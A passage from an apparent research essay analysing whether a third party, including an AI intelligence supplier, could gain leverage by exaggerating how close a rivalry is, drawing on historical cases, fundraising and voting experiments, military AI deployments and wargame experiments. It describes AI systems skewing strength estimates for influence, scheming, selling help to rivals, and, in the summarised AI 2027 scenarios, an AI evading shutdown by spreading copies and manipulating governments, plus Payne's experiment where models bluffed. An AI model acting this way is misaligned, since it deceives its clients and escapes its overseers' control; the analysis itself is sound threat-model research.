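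Exposing the bluff was dangerous too. The Kennedy administration did it in a public speech by the deputy secretary of defence, although the president and his brother had a private channel to Khrushchev. Naftali found no sign that anyone had suggested using it. Khrushchev didn't back down. Once he could no longer pretend that the Soviets were ahead, he tried to deter the Americans by putting pressure on them around the world, and Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The link between the speech and the crisis is one historian's interpretation, but it suggests that how a rival exposes a lie about relative strength can matter as much as discovering it.

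### The Gehlen Organization

Reinhard Gehlen headed the German army's intelligence on the eastern front from 1942. *American Intelligence and the Gehlen Organization, 1945-49* (Ruffner, 1997), a study by a CIA historian, describes how he hid his branch's files in Bavaria as the Soviet army closed in on Berlin. Gehlen expected the Western Allies and the Soviet Union to become rivals soon after the war, and thought his knowledge of the Soviet forces would then be very valuable. The US Army hired him and his staff, and the CIA took over the organisation in 1949.

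Gehlen gained from American worry about Soviet strength, and the Americans had little ability to check what he told them. By October 1946 he and his colleague Hermann Baun claimed to have about 600 agents in the Soviet zone of Germany. The few American officers on the operation barely knew who these agents were. That month the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, criticised Gehlen's evaluators for "drawing broad conclusions from inadequate evidence" and found no sign that his agents had reached high levels in any political or economic body. The operation cost $2.5 million a year, about 20 times as much as the Group's own mission in Germany.

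None of this shows that Gehlen exaggerated on purpose, and there is some evidence that he didn't. A CIA file on him attributes his work to a strong personal conviction that the Soviet army threatened Western civilisation. He had also called that army formidable before his living depended on it, and Hitler dismissed him in April 1945 after rejecting his pessimistic assessments of Soviet strength. The CIA's *Review The Service*, a review of Gehlen's memoirs, praises his wartime work on the size and organisation of enemy forces. His wartime reports are good evidence that he was sincere, but they don't show that his later, paid reports on the Soviet army were accurate.

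Gehlen's American customers came to trust him, and the Army considered his operation one of its most dependable sources. In 1947 an official named Samuel Bossard spent two months examining it and found no evidence that the Germans had abused the Americans' trust, a sharp reversal of the earlier criticism. But general satisfaction and a large budget aren't enough to pass the test of payment. Someone would have to compare Gehlen's figures for Soviet forces with the real ones, then show that inflated figures brought in money that accurate ones would not have.

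Gehlen also wasn't free to choose between the rivals, because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to hand him over. According to a CIA history quoted by the National Security Archive, his organisation "suffered devastating penetrations by the KGB", the Soviet security service. A customer who doesn't know who a supplier's agents are can't rule out that some of them work for the other side.

### Sellers who supply both rivals

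Basil Zaharoff, an arms salesman who worked for the Swedish industrialist Thorsten Nordenfelt, is the stock example of someone profiting from both sides of a rivalry. In the usual story, he sold Greece a submarine in the 1880s, then used the sale to frighten the Ottoman Empire into buying two. The boats were unstable, and neither navy got much use out of them.

The sales happened, and the seller gained from them. But much of what people repeat about Zaharoff's early career comes from later, rather sensational biographies, so it is hard to establish what he told Ottoman officials. The case passes the test of knowledge only if he told them that the Greek boat was a serious threat while knowing that it barely worked. The Ottoman navy might also have wanted submarines because they were new, whatever Greece had bought. The story is mostly about an arms race in which the dealer sells real but poor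 weapons to each side in turn. He needed each navy to worry about what the other had just bought, whether or not the two were close in strength.

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train much of the world's AI, is a more recent and much more disputed case. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier restrictions, to China. At the end of that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that China was very close behind the United States in AI. In November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and within hours Nvidia issued a milder statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America".

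The remarks sound exaggerated, but independent measurements of the gap differ. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. On that leaderboard, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Someone looking at the votes could honestly call the contest very close, but seven months is a long time in this field. Neither figure measures the American lead in making advanced chips. "Nanoseconds" is a figure of speech, and "going to win" is a forecast that no measurement of the present gap could refute.

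Nvidia could also gain or lose from a belief that the race is close. Huang argued that export controls push China to develop its own chips, and a close race makes it easier to say the controls have failed. But officials who believe China is about to catch up might tighten the controls, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. The government later relaxed its position, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of a stronger chip, the H200. Trade negotiations with China and direct lobbying were going on at the same time, so nobody can tell from this sequence what, if anything, the remarks about closeness contributed.

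There is no public evidence that Huang privately thought the gap was larger than he said, so the case does not establish knowledge, and it leaves belief and payment open. It does raise the possibility of the second tactic, because a company that sells powerful chips to the side that is behind can make the contest closer in fact, regardless of what it says or intends.

### Cortés in Mexico

People who worry that a weak party could outmanoeuvre strong ones often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses it to argue that a fairly small AI might take over the world without overwhelming technology. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Local groups that resented Aztec rule joined him as he went. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops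 and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

The Spaniards therefore made up roughly 1% of their own side. Their numbers understate their importance, because they had steel armour, horses, guns and 13 boats on the lake around the city. Still, Cortés's force was much smaller relative to its allies than the third party in the running example, which adds 8 to B's 40.

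In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés gained by joining the weaker side and making it stronger, and because his opponents never united against him. The account doesn't have him misleading anyone about how the Aztecs and their enemies compared in strength. His second letter to the Spanish king is evidence that he meant to keep his opponents divided. He wrote that he had been pleased to see the hostility between the Aztecs and the people of Tlaxcala, and that he had told each of them that he valued its friendship more than the other's. He had reason to make himself look clever, because he was seeking approval for an expedition that had defied the governor of Cuba. Even taken at face value, the letter describes playing two enemies off against each other, not giving a false report of their relative strength.

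Historians also dispute how much the outcome owed to Cortés. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, credits Spanish technology together with strategic and diplomatic skill. Readers objected that smallpox was the main cause, as books by Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond suggest. He added a caveat about times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His third example supports his view, since no epidemic played a part in the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean.

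Matthew Restall's objection in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) is harder to answer. Restall stressed the role of native allies, who fought for their own aims, and rejected the picture of a few exceptional men outwitting an empire. Tlaxcala was an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades before any Spaniard arrived. To the Tlaxcalans, the Spaniards were a small force with unusual weapons that could tip a long contest, so it made sense to recruit them. Cortés then looks more like a swing player whose help was worth having than a manipulator. If Tlaxcala made a mistake, it was in judging what he would do after they had won.

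### Donors who hear that their side is losing

Unlike these cases, an experiment can change only the message and measure how much money it raises. *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence* (Rogers and Moore, 2014) reports two field experiments on political fundraising emails, with more than a million observations. Some emails emphasised polls showing the supporter's preferred candidate barely losing, and others emphasised polls showing the candidate barely winning. The "barely losing" emails raised 55% more money.

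Campaigns seem to have worked this out too. Rogers and Moore also examined emails from the 2012 presidential campaigns and found that both Obama's and Romney's were more likely to say their candidate was barely losing than barely winning. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2014), in *New NYT*, described the same pattern in the congressional elections two years later, with both parties claiming to be on the brink of defeat. Two candidates can't both be behind in the same race, but the donors on each side get different emails and have little reason to compare them. A third party that told each rival the other was stronger than it really was would also depend on the rivals not comparing what they were told.

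This experiment comes closest to passing all four tests, but it still falls short. The campaigns raised more money, and random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the message. But a campaign usually has several polls to choose from, and one that emphasises its worst poll isn't necessarily saying anything it knows to be false. The experiment also measured donations, not beliefs, so donors may have thought the race was closer or simply felt alarmed. Harvard, which had published the study as a working paper, later removed it at the authors' request without giving a reason. The reason may be harmless, but the 55% figure deserves less confidence than it would if the full paper were still available there.

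The result is also hard to apply here because both emails described a close race. The experiment compared being just behind with being just ahead, not a close contest with a lopsided one. A swing player is worth as much to a rival that is slightly behind as to one that is ahead by the same margin, and a single small donation does about the same good in both cases. If donors cared only about changing the outcome of the race, the two emails should have raised similar amounts.

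The difference may arise because donors think about what they can achieve together. A large amount of help is worth more to the side that is slightly behind, because it can put that side ahead. Or the prospect of losing may upset people more than the prospect of a narrow win reassures them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would apply easily to a government working out what an ally is worth.

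In Rogers and Moore's survey experiments, supporters were more motivated when their candidate was barely losing, but uncommitted voters preferred candidates who were barely winning. A campaign would therefore like its donors to think it is slightly behind and everyone else to think it is slightly ahead. Two rivals courting a third party could face the same tension. A rival that advertises its weakness to raise support at home may drive away a third party that wants to be on the winning side.

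### Voters who think the race is close

Experiments on voting test the effect of perceived closeness more directly. In the standard economic account, people weigh the time and effort of voting against the chance that their vote decides the result, so more of them should vote when they think the race is close. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, tested this in US elections for governor. They asked people how close they thought the race would be, showed them polls that indicated either a close race or a comfortable lead, and asked again. The polls changed people's beliefs, but turnout didn't depend on how close they thought the race was. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little connection between poll information and turnout.

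A poll can change people's beliefs about how close an election is without changing whether they vote, because one vote hardly ever decides the result. Suppose a voter would value her candidate's victory at $10,000, and a new poll raises her estimate of the chance that her vote decides the race from one in ten million to one in a million. The expected value of her vote rises tenfold, but only from a tenth of a cent to one cent, which is too little to persuade anyone to vote. People who vote from duty or habit would do so anyway.

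The participants also initially overestimated the chance of a very close election, so another poll suggesting a near tie may not have told them much. Similarly, exaggeration may have little effect on a rival that already thinks the third party's choice decides everything. Gerber and colleagues add that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs, especially in the larger experiment. If a message hardly changes what people think, unchanged turnout is weak evidence about whether closeness motivates them.

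A later experiment had the opposite result. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, telephoned voters in seven states. They told some voters that a certain kind of contest was decided by fewer votes, and told others that it was decided by more. The first message produced higher turnout than either the second or an ordinary reminder to vote.

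Biggers and colleagues described a whole class of contests to partly avoid a problem with polls about a single race, which can change other beliefs too. A voter who learns that a race is close may conclude that the candidates are better, or that the issues matter more, than she had thought. The message may still have worked partly by reminding people that votes count, rather than by changing a calculation about one race. Together, the two studies suggest that perceived closeness can affect what people do, but not reliably enough to assume the effect in advance.

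Neither result applies directly to rivals competing for an ally. At a believed gap of 4, the third party's choice changes A's chance of winning by 61 percentage points, while a single vote changes a candidate's chance by something like one in a million. It is therefore sensible for A to offer a great deal for the third party's support, even though a voter can sensibly ignore a close poll. For this reason, the flat turnout in Gerber and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence that rivals would also fail to respond.

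I expect a government dealing with a swing player to be harder to fool than a campaign donor. Donors give small sums, can't bargain over the price, and may never find out whether the race was as tight as the fundraising email claimed. They also want the same result as the campaign asking for their money, so it is reasonable for them to trust it somewhat. A government has more at stake, more people to check the claim, and less reason to trust the swing player, whose interests differ from its own. But the missile gap is a reason not to put much weight on this difference. The American government had excellent analysts and enormous stakes, and almost everyone in it who made an estimate was wrong in the same direction for years.

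A closer experiment would test knowledge, belief and payment together. It would give two rivals hidden strengths and a prize to fight over, and let a paid third player report on each to the other before the rivals make offers for its help. The experimenter would know the true gap in strength and what each player believed, and could compare the offers with those made without any reports.

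## Whether an AI supplying intelligence would have the position and the motive

An AI system that analyses intelligence could come to know more about both rivals than either knows about the other, which would put it in the broker's position. To gain by making a lopsided contest look close, it would need five things to be true:

1. Rivals rely on an AI to estimate the balance of strength between them.
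2. The AI's influence grows when the contest looks close.
3. The AI has aims that this influence serves.
4. The AI can shade its estimates convincingly.
5. Nobody catches it.

For an AI, leverage would probably mean computing power, access to secret networks or permission to act without asking, rather than something like a naval base. Premises 1 to 3 concern position and motive, while premises 4 and 5 concern skill and detection, which people can partly test by experiment. An AI can do harm even if some premises are false. For example, a model with no aims could help start a war if its mistakes made the weaker rival overconfident.

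### How far governments rely on AI

The best-known military system is Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. In late 2024 Maven incorporated Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Commanders could then ask for lists of a certain kind of target, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

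The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, by the White House's count. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with steadier funding by the end of the fiscal year (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). NATO's own version became fully operational in June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan).

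US intelligence agencies already use AI to produce reports. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was circulating reports in 2025 that no human had touched. These reports carry a label showing commanders and the president whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or did both, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, told DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, that AI would make tasks lasting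 days or weeks go much faster.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that AI would draft "key judgments", the main conclusions of a report, but wouldn't do the analysts' thinking for them. Drafting conclusions is hard to separate from doing the thinking, because an analyst who starts from a draft has to find a reason to change it, and may not look for one when short of time.

Less is public about China. A Pentagon report described by DefenseScoop (2025) found that Beijing kept investing in AI to analyse intelligence and assist decisions. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found military procurement documents showing that the Chinese army is adopting models such as DeepSeek. Chinese military experts envisage using them at every stage from surveillance to command, although some powerful institutions remain sceptical. According to The Decoder's summary of their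 work, researchers at Georgetown University worry that the army may use AI to make up for inexperienced officers and so misread military and diplomatic signals.

Most of this work doesn't directly assess who would win a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the targeting systems generate as many potential targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes bring victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking American forces in November. Leaders who judged the war by the number of targets destroyed would have thought it more lopsided than it was, even if every entry on the list was accurate.

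A few uses come closer to estimating the balance. In March 2026 the US Air Force held a two-week wargame with WarMatrix, a new system that uses AI to analyse simulated battles faster. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that the results informed the service's leaders about what forces they might need, though human judgement stayed central to deciding what happened in the game. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the American command used Claude for assessing intelligence, simulating battles and finding targets. A simulated battle has a winner, so whoever builds or runs the simulation supplies part of an estimate of relative strength.

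Accounts differ on how much these systems contribute. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that Claude's role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents, and that language models could not yet suggest strategies. Models improved quickly during the rest of the year, so that judgement is probably out of date.

Other accounts come from people with something at stake. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that the military was also using Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, Fields (2026) quotes him as listing "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" among its functions, which would mean challenging assumptions about where enemy forces are. Fields reports that Stanley credited Grok with enabling strikes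 on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story in Space War about the same statement, gives the credit to Maven. The government had filed the statement to defend an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a strong reason to make Grok sound vital.

The most serious dispute is over what caused a mistaken missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and he thought an AI would probably have noticed the school. An investigation summarised by The Decoder found that the military had missed an analyst's note about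 changes at the site and that its systems didn't exchange information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what part Claude had played, as Stan reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November. Tracing a slight slant in an AI's estimate of a whole army would be even harder than establishing what it contributed to one strike.

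Premise 1 is therefore true of the material that goes into an estimate of the balance, at least in the United States, but there is no public evidence that any government takes the overall estimate from an AI. Making the overall estimate themselves may not protect the rivals much. In the running example, suppose A's staff add up B's strength but take the numbers of B's tanks, launchers and aircraft from an AI whose counts are all 40% too high. Even if their arithmetic is correct, they will put B at 56 instead of 40.

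### Who gains when the contest looks close

Most military AI advises one side and can't threaten to switch to the other. Suppose A's AI asks for computing power or authority that would add 8 to A's strength. The most A should give is what it would give a swing player to help it rather than stay neutral.

For the contest where the lead matters but luck plays some part, the table compares this adviser with a swing player of strength 8 and with a much more powerful adviser whose help would add 30.

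| What the client believes | Swing player with strength 8 | Adviser that would add 8 | Adviser that would add 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 20 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Ahead by 4 | 61 | 23 | 31 |
| Level | 66 | 33 | 50 |
| Behind by 4 | 61 | 38 | 68 |
| Behind by 12 | 29 | 23 | 89 |
| Behind by 20 | 8 | 7 | 86 |

The swing player does best when its client thinks the rivals are level, but an adviser does best when its client thinks it is behind by half of what the adviser would add. This is because the adviser's help then moves the client from behind to equally far ahead. The best deficit is 4 for the weaker adviser and 15 for the stronger one, whose price then reaches 91.

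If client A is really ahead by 20, any report that shrinks its believed lead makes both the swing player and the adviser more valuable, until A thinks the rivals are level. Past that point the swing player has no reason to continue, but the adviser can gain more by convincing A that it is behind. The more an AI adviser can offer, the larger this extra gain. An adviser that would add only 8 gains just 5 more by going past level, so it has already gained most of what it can from exaggerating. One that would add 30 can nearly double its price, from 50 to 91, by convincing A that it is well behind.

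B is really behind by 20, so the weaker adviser gains by exaggerating how close the contest is. Telling B that it trails by only 4 raises the price this adviser can ask from 7 to 38, because B then thinks a little help could be enough to win. The stronger adviser can already ask for 86 by telling the truth. It would gain at most 5 by making B's position look slightly better, and would get less if it made the contest look close.

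One model might also advise both rivals, though the nearest real cases fall short of that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said that the American and Israeli militaries, which are allies, were both using Maven. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* covers a report by Anthropic that a user linked to Iran tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. People on both sides of the same conflict had therefore turned to Claude, with very different degrees of permission. Neither article suggests that Claude told the two sides how their strengths compared.

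Copies of one model working for two enemies would normally have no way to exchange messages. They could still share a habit, but that wouldn't necessarily make the contest look close to both clients. Suppose every copy overstates the enemy's strength by 16. A hears that B has 56, so A thinks its lead is only 4. B hears that A has 76, so B thinks it is 36 behind and that a further 8 would be nearly worthless. To convince both rivals that the gap is 4, the copies would have to know which client was ahead and make opposite errors, which would look much more like a plan than a habit.

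A model that both sides depended on could also change who wins by working well for one and badly for the other. If it did this secretly, it would influence the outcome but have no leverage, because neither side would know to offer it anything for its help. To gain leverage, it would have to let at least one rival know that it would favor whichever side offered it more, and a government that learned this would probably try to switch the model off before trying to bargain with it.

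An AI is a swing player in the strict sense only if it independently chooses whom to help. It would have to be able to refuse one side, offer itself to the other and keep whatever it was given. Today a company or a government makes those choices. Anthropic came closest to using such choices as leverage in early 2026, when it refused to relax its restrictions on using Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take months, as Olson noted, so the company had some bargaining power.

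But Anthropic couldn't credibly threaten to help Iran instead, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that the agency wanted several vendors. A replaceable supplier is worth only the cost and delay of replacing it, however close the client thinks the contest is.

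As stated, Premise 2 is true only for the independent AI, which governments don't yet face. An adviser to the rival that is ahead gains something if the contest looks close, but a capable adviser would gain more by telling that rival it was behind.

### Where a slant could come from

Premise 3 is that the AI has aims its influence would serve. In the most dramatic version, the AI schemes, deliberately skewing an estimate because it has worked out that doing so will get it something it wants.

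Sceptics can fairly reply that present models don't seem to pursue any goal for very long. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and role. A copy that summarises documents for one military command doesn't remember what another copy did elsewhere, unless somebody connects them. Leverage also takes time to become useful, so an AI would have to keep the same aim for months, through updates, while its maker prepared a successor and its client considered other suppliers. Claude was part of Maven when the war began in February, and by June Grok was too. If a scheming Claude had gained influence over the Pentagon, a competitor's product would have been well placed to inherit it.

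This is a good argument against an AI that secretly plans for years, but a shorter plan might be enough. An aim only has to last as long as the task, and governments intend to give AI longer tasks. Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade and to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Someone could also give an AI the aim without meaning harm, for example by telling an agent to make sure a surveillance programme keeps its funding. Copies of a model might not need to exchange messages to coordinate, since they are likely to draw similar conclusions from similar facts.

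Training may also leave lasting tendencies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, suggests that a model starts with something like reflexes and later acquires "drives" because certain habits help it succeed in training. One example is a tendency to frame its own results in the best possible light. This is presented as partly speculation. Researchers can't yet read a large network's goals directly from its internals, so they have to infer them from how it behaves in different settings.

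Influence is useful for almost any aim, so an AI wouldn't need sinister goals to want more of it. But it would still need a reason to seek influence by making the contest look close. An AI that wanted to stay in use might do better by being accurate, because a client that catches an adviser exaggerating may replace it. Exaggeration is more attractive if the client can't check the estimates, or if the AI expects to gain something soon that the client can't take back. At present, the argument that AIs would scheme depends more on what models could become than on evidence of what they want.

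Training can bias an AI's assessments even if the AI has no motive to mislead. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, warns that Chinese military analysts may become less objective if they use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology or trained on biased analysis. The American think tank FPRI (2025) reports that Chinese subordinates tend to filter intelligence to suit their leaders' expectations, which could give those leaders a false sense of readiness. A model trained on such filtered reports might reproduce the bias even after the officers who wrote them had retired.

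Reviewers elsewhere might teach the opposite lesson. If they punish missed threats more severely than false alarms, a model trained on their ratings will learn to overstate threats. The direction of the bias matters a good deal for the risk of war. Suppose copies of one model flatter both rivals, each understating the enemy's strength by 16. A then thinks it is nearly certain to win, while B puts A's chance at only 69%. Their estimates differ by 31 points, more than the 20 they would jointly lose by fighting, so there is no deal that both prefer to war.

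If the copies instead overstate the enemy's chance of winning by 16 points, A puts its own chance at 69% and B thinks A is nearly certain to win. A would settle for 59 or more and B would concede almost anything, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. Overstating the enemy's chances has dangers that this simple model leaves out, such as an arms race or a rush to strike first. Still, an AI that tells leaders what they want to hear may threaten peace more than one that exaggerates the threat, and it would not be seeking leverage.

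Vendors and agencies have clearer motives than any model. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) describes contracts with American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon as lifelines for AI companies whose market values were at risk of falling. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, argues that the first nation to make full use of AI agents in military decisions will shape the century. This is easy to recognise as a sales pitch, but the same commercial interest would be harder to spot in an estimate of how many launchers the enemy has.

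A vendor could inflate an estimate without writing a false report. A system that searches satellite images needs a confidence threshold for counting a blurred shape as a launcher, and a lower threshold produces a higher count. Someone could defend a low threshold as caution, much as Air Force analysts could defend their worst-case figures for Soviet missiles. An agency that wants a larger budget could inflate the estimate even more easily, since it chooses what material the AI is given and what question it answers. Amodei's remark about Minab suggests that a vendor may know little about how its model is being used. That would make it hard for the vendor to steer a particular estimate, but it could still shape the model before delivery.

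Outsiders may also be able to corrupt the intelligence an AI supplies. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls language models vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and Recorded Future thinks Chinese counterintelligence could use AI to create convincing false material for Western analysts. In the running example, B would benefit from planting evidence that it had 56, and A's AI could then report that evidence in good faith.

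There is no public evidence that any vendor or agency has made an AI exaggerate an enemy's strength. Still, a seller's interest is the possible source of slant that needs the fewest assumptions, because the motive already exists and people have acted on similar ones before. Vendors of military AI mostly sell to one side, so this motive gives them a reason to tell the client that it is behind. Making each rival falsely believe that the other is close would take either a schemer or someone who controlled what both were told.

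### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published two stories in which AI systems manipulate rival states. They illustrate how the premises might fit together, but can't show that the events are likely.

*AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. Later, each side's AI warns of the other's new weapons. Each AI is an adviser to one side, and neither offers to defect. A government that fears the enemy's weapons has a reason to give its own AI more resources and authority, whether or not the contest is close. If the weapons exist, an honest adviser would give the same warning. If the AIs exaggerate, both governments overestimate their enemy, so the side that is ahead may think the race is close, while the side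 that is behind thinks it is losing badly.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) depicts an AI that chooses whom to help. Agent-4, which has developed goals opposed to those of its makers at OpenBrain, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's model. After the United States orders it shut down, it spreads copies of itself around the internet. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to put their countries on "a level playing field" with the United States. It warns that countries that decline will soon fall behind those that accept.

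Agent-4 tells these countries that they are far behind the United States, not close to it, and that the Americans could be out of reach within a year. In the story, this is roughly true. It offers to narrow the actual gap by arming the weaker side. It also sows distrust by claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

Agent-4 also differs from a swing player in the terms on which it offers help. A swing player's help is valuable to one rival partly because the other can't have it too, but Agent-4 makes itself available to any government with enough computers, as well as to companies and criminals. Being used gives it computing power, access to weapons and the attention of officials. The United States tries to win over the governments that might use Agent-4, rather than offering Agent-4 something to stay neutral. It offers to share 15% of its AI computing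 power with governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start to use Agent-4.

The story ends in a bargain that gives Agent-4 and its Chinese partner rights to three-quarters of space, although both sides know the two would probably lose an all-out conflict with the United States. The two get these terms because they can do terrible damage and the American AI is much more anxious to avoid a war. In the basic bargaining model, a rival that expects great harm from fighting also accepts a worse deal, even when neither side is wrong about who would win.

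Kokotajlo comments that events seem to move a bit too fast and the outcome seems a bit too optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in his group's wargames. The scenario's main author says he let the final deal hold largely because the alternative was harder to model. Although any plot was available, with superhuman AIs to carry it out, neither scenario relies on convincing both rivals that a lopsided contest is close. This is slight evidence, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A weak third party with little to offer has to make its small contribution look decisive, whereas an AI that can arm a country or frighten its government has more direct ways to become important.

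## What experiments show about AI systems misleading rivals and users

To gain leverage by making a contest look closer than it is, an AI would have to skew its estimate of the rivals' relative strength and get the client to believe it. Researchers have begun to measure what models do when they could gain by misleading someone. Most of their experiments cast the model as a rival, a haggler or a salesman, roles in which people expect it to bend the truth a little. A supplier of intelligence instead reports on someone else's strength. Stronger models have also replaced nearly all the models tested, so a tested model's failure to deceive is weak evidence about its successors.

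### Rival leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

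Signals and actions came from one list of 30 steps. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only verbal descriptions. An action counted as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
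| Action stopped short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average error in forecasting the opponent | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average lean of the forecasts | 6 too aggressive | 43 too mild | 55 too aggressive |

By this measure, Claude broke its signals on 28% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 25% and Gemini on 50%. Opponents rated Gemini's signals highly credible only 21% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude and 52% for GPT-5.2. Gemini won the fewest games against the other models, four out of 12, while Claude won eight. Three models are too few to tell whether Gemini won fewer games because its signals were unreliable.

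Claude's deception seems to have worked better. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the actions scored below 200, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced, as did 60% of those above 500. Its opponents had a record of this and still trusted it. A supplier of intelligence that was accurate about small matters and dishonest about large ones would hope to be trusted in the same way. The difference between small and large actions comes partly from sorting turns by the action taken, because an action near the bottom of the scale has little room to exceed its signal.

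Some broken signals weren't deceptive. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. It also explains Payne's most dramatic example, in which GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then signalled a nuclear campaign scored at 725 and launched all-out war, scored at 1,000. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signalled, and the simulation raised the move to 1,000. If Payne's totals also count accidental escalations as the models' choices, they overstate how often models went further than they had said they would.

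A supplier that wants to mislead a client needs some idea of how the client will react. The forecasts suggest that models have such an idea, but the forecasts were wrong at some of the most important moments. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline, becoming far more aggressive as time ran out. In one of these games, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted a milder action than the one GPT-5.2 took.

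The forecasts were private, so no model gained by distorting them, but two of the three models were still biased. GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, and Gemini overestimated it. If they were used as intelligence analysts, GPT-5.2 might reassure a client and Gemini might alarm one, without either trying to mislead anyone.

Payne's models were players signalling their own intentions, and they never had to tell a client how strong someone else was. Their behaviour is good evidence that a model will say one thing and do another in a contest where bluffing is normal, but much weaker evidence of how a model behaves when its job is to inform.

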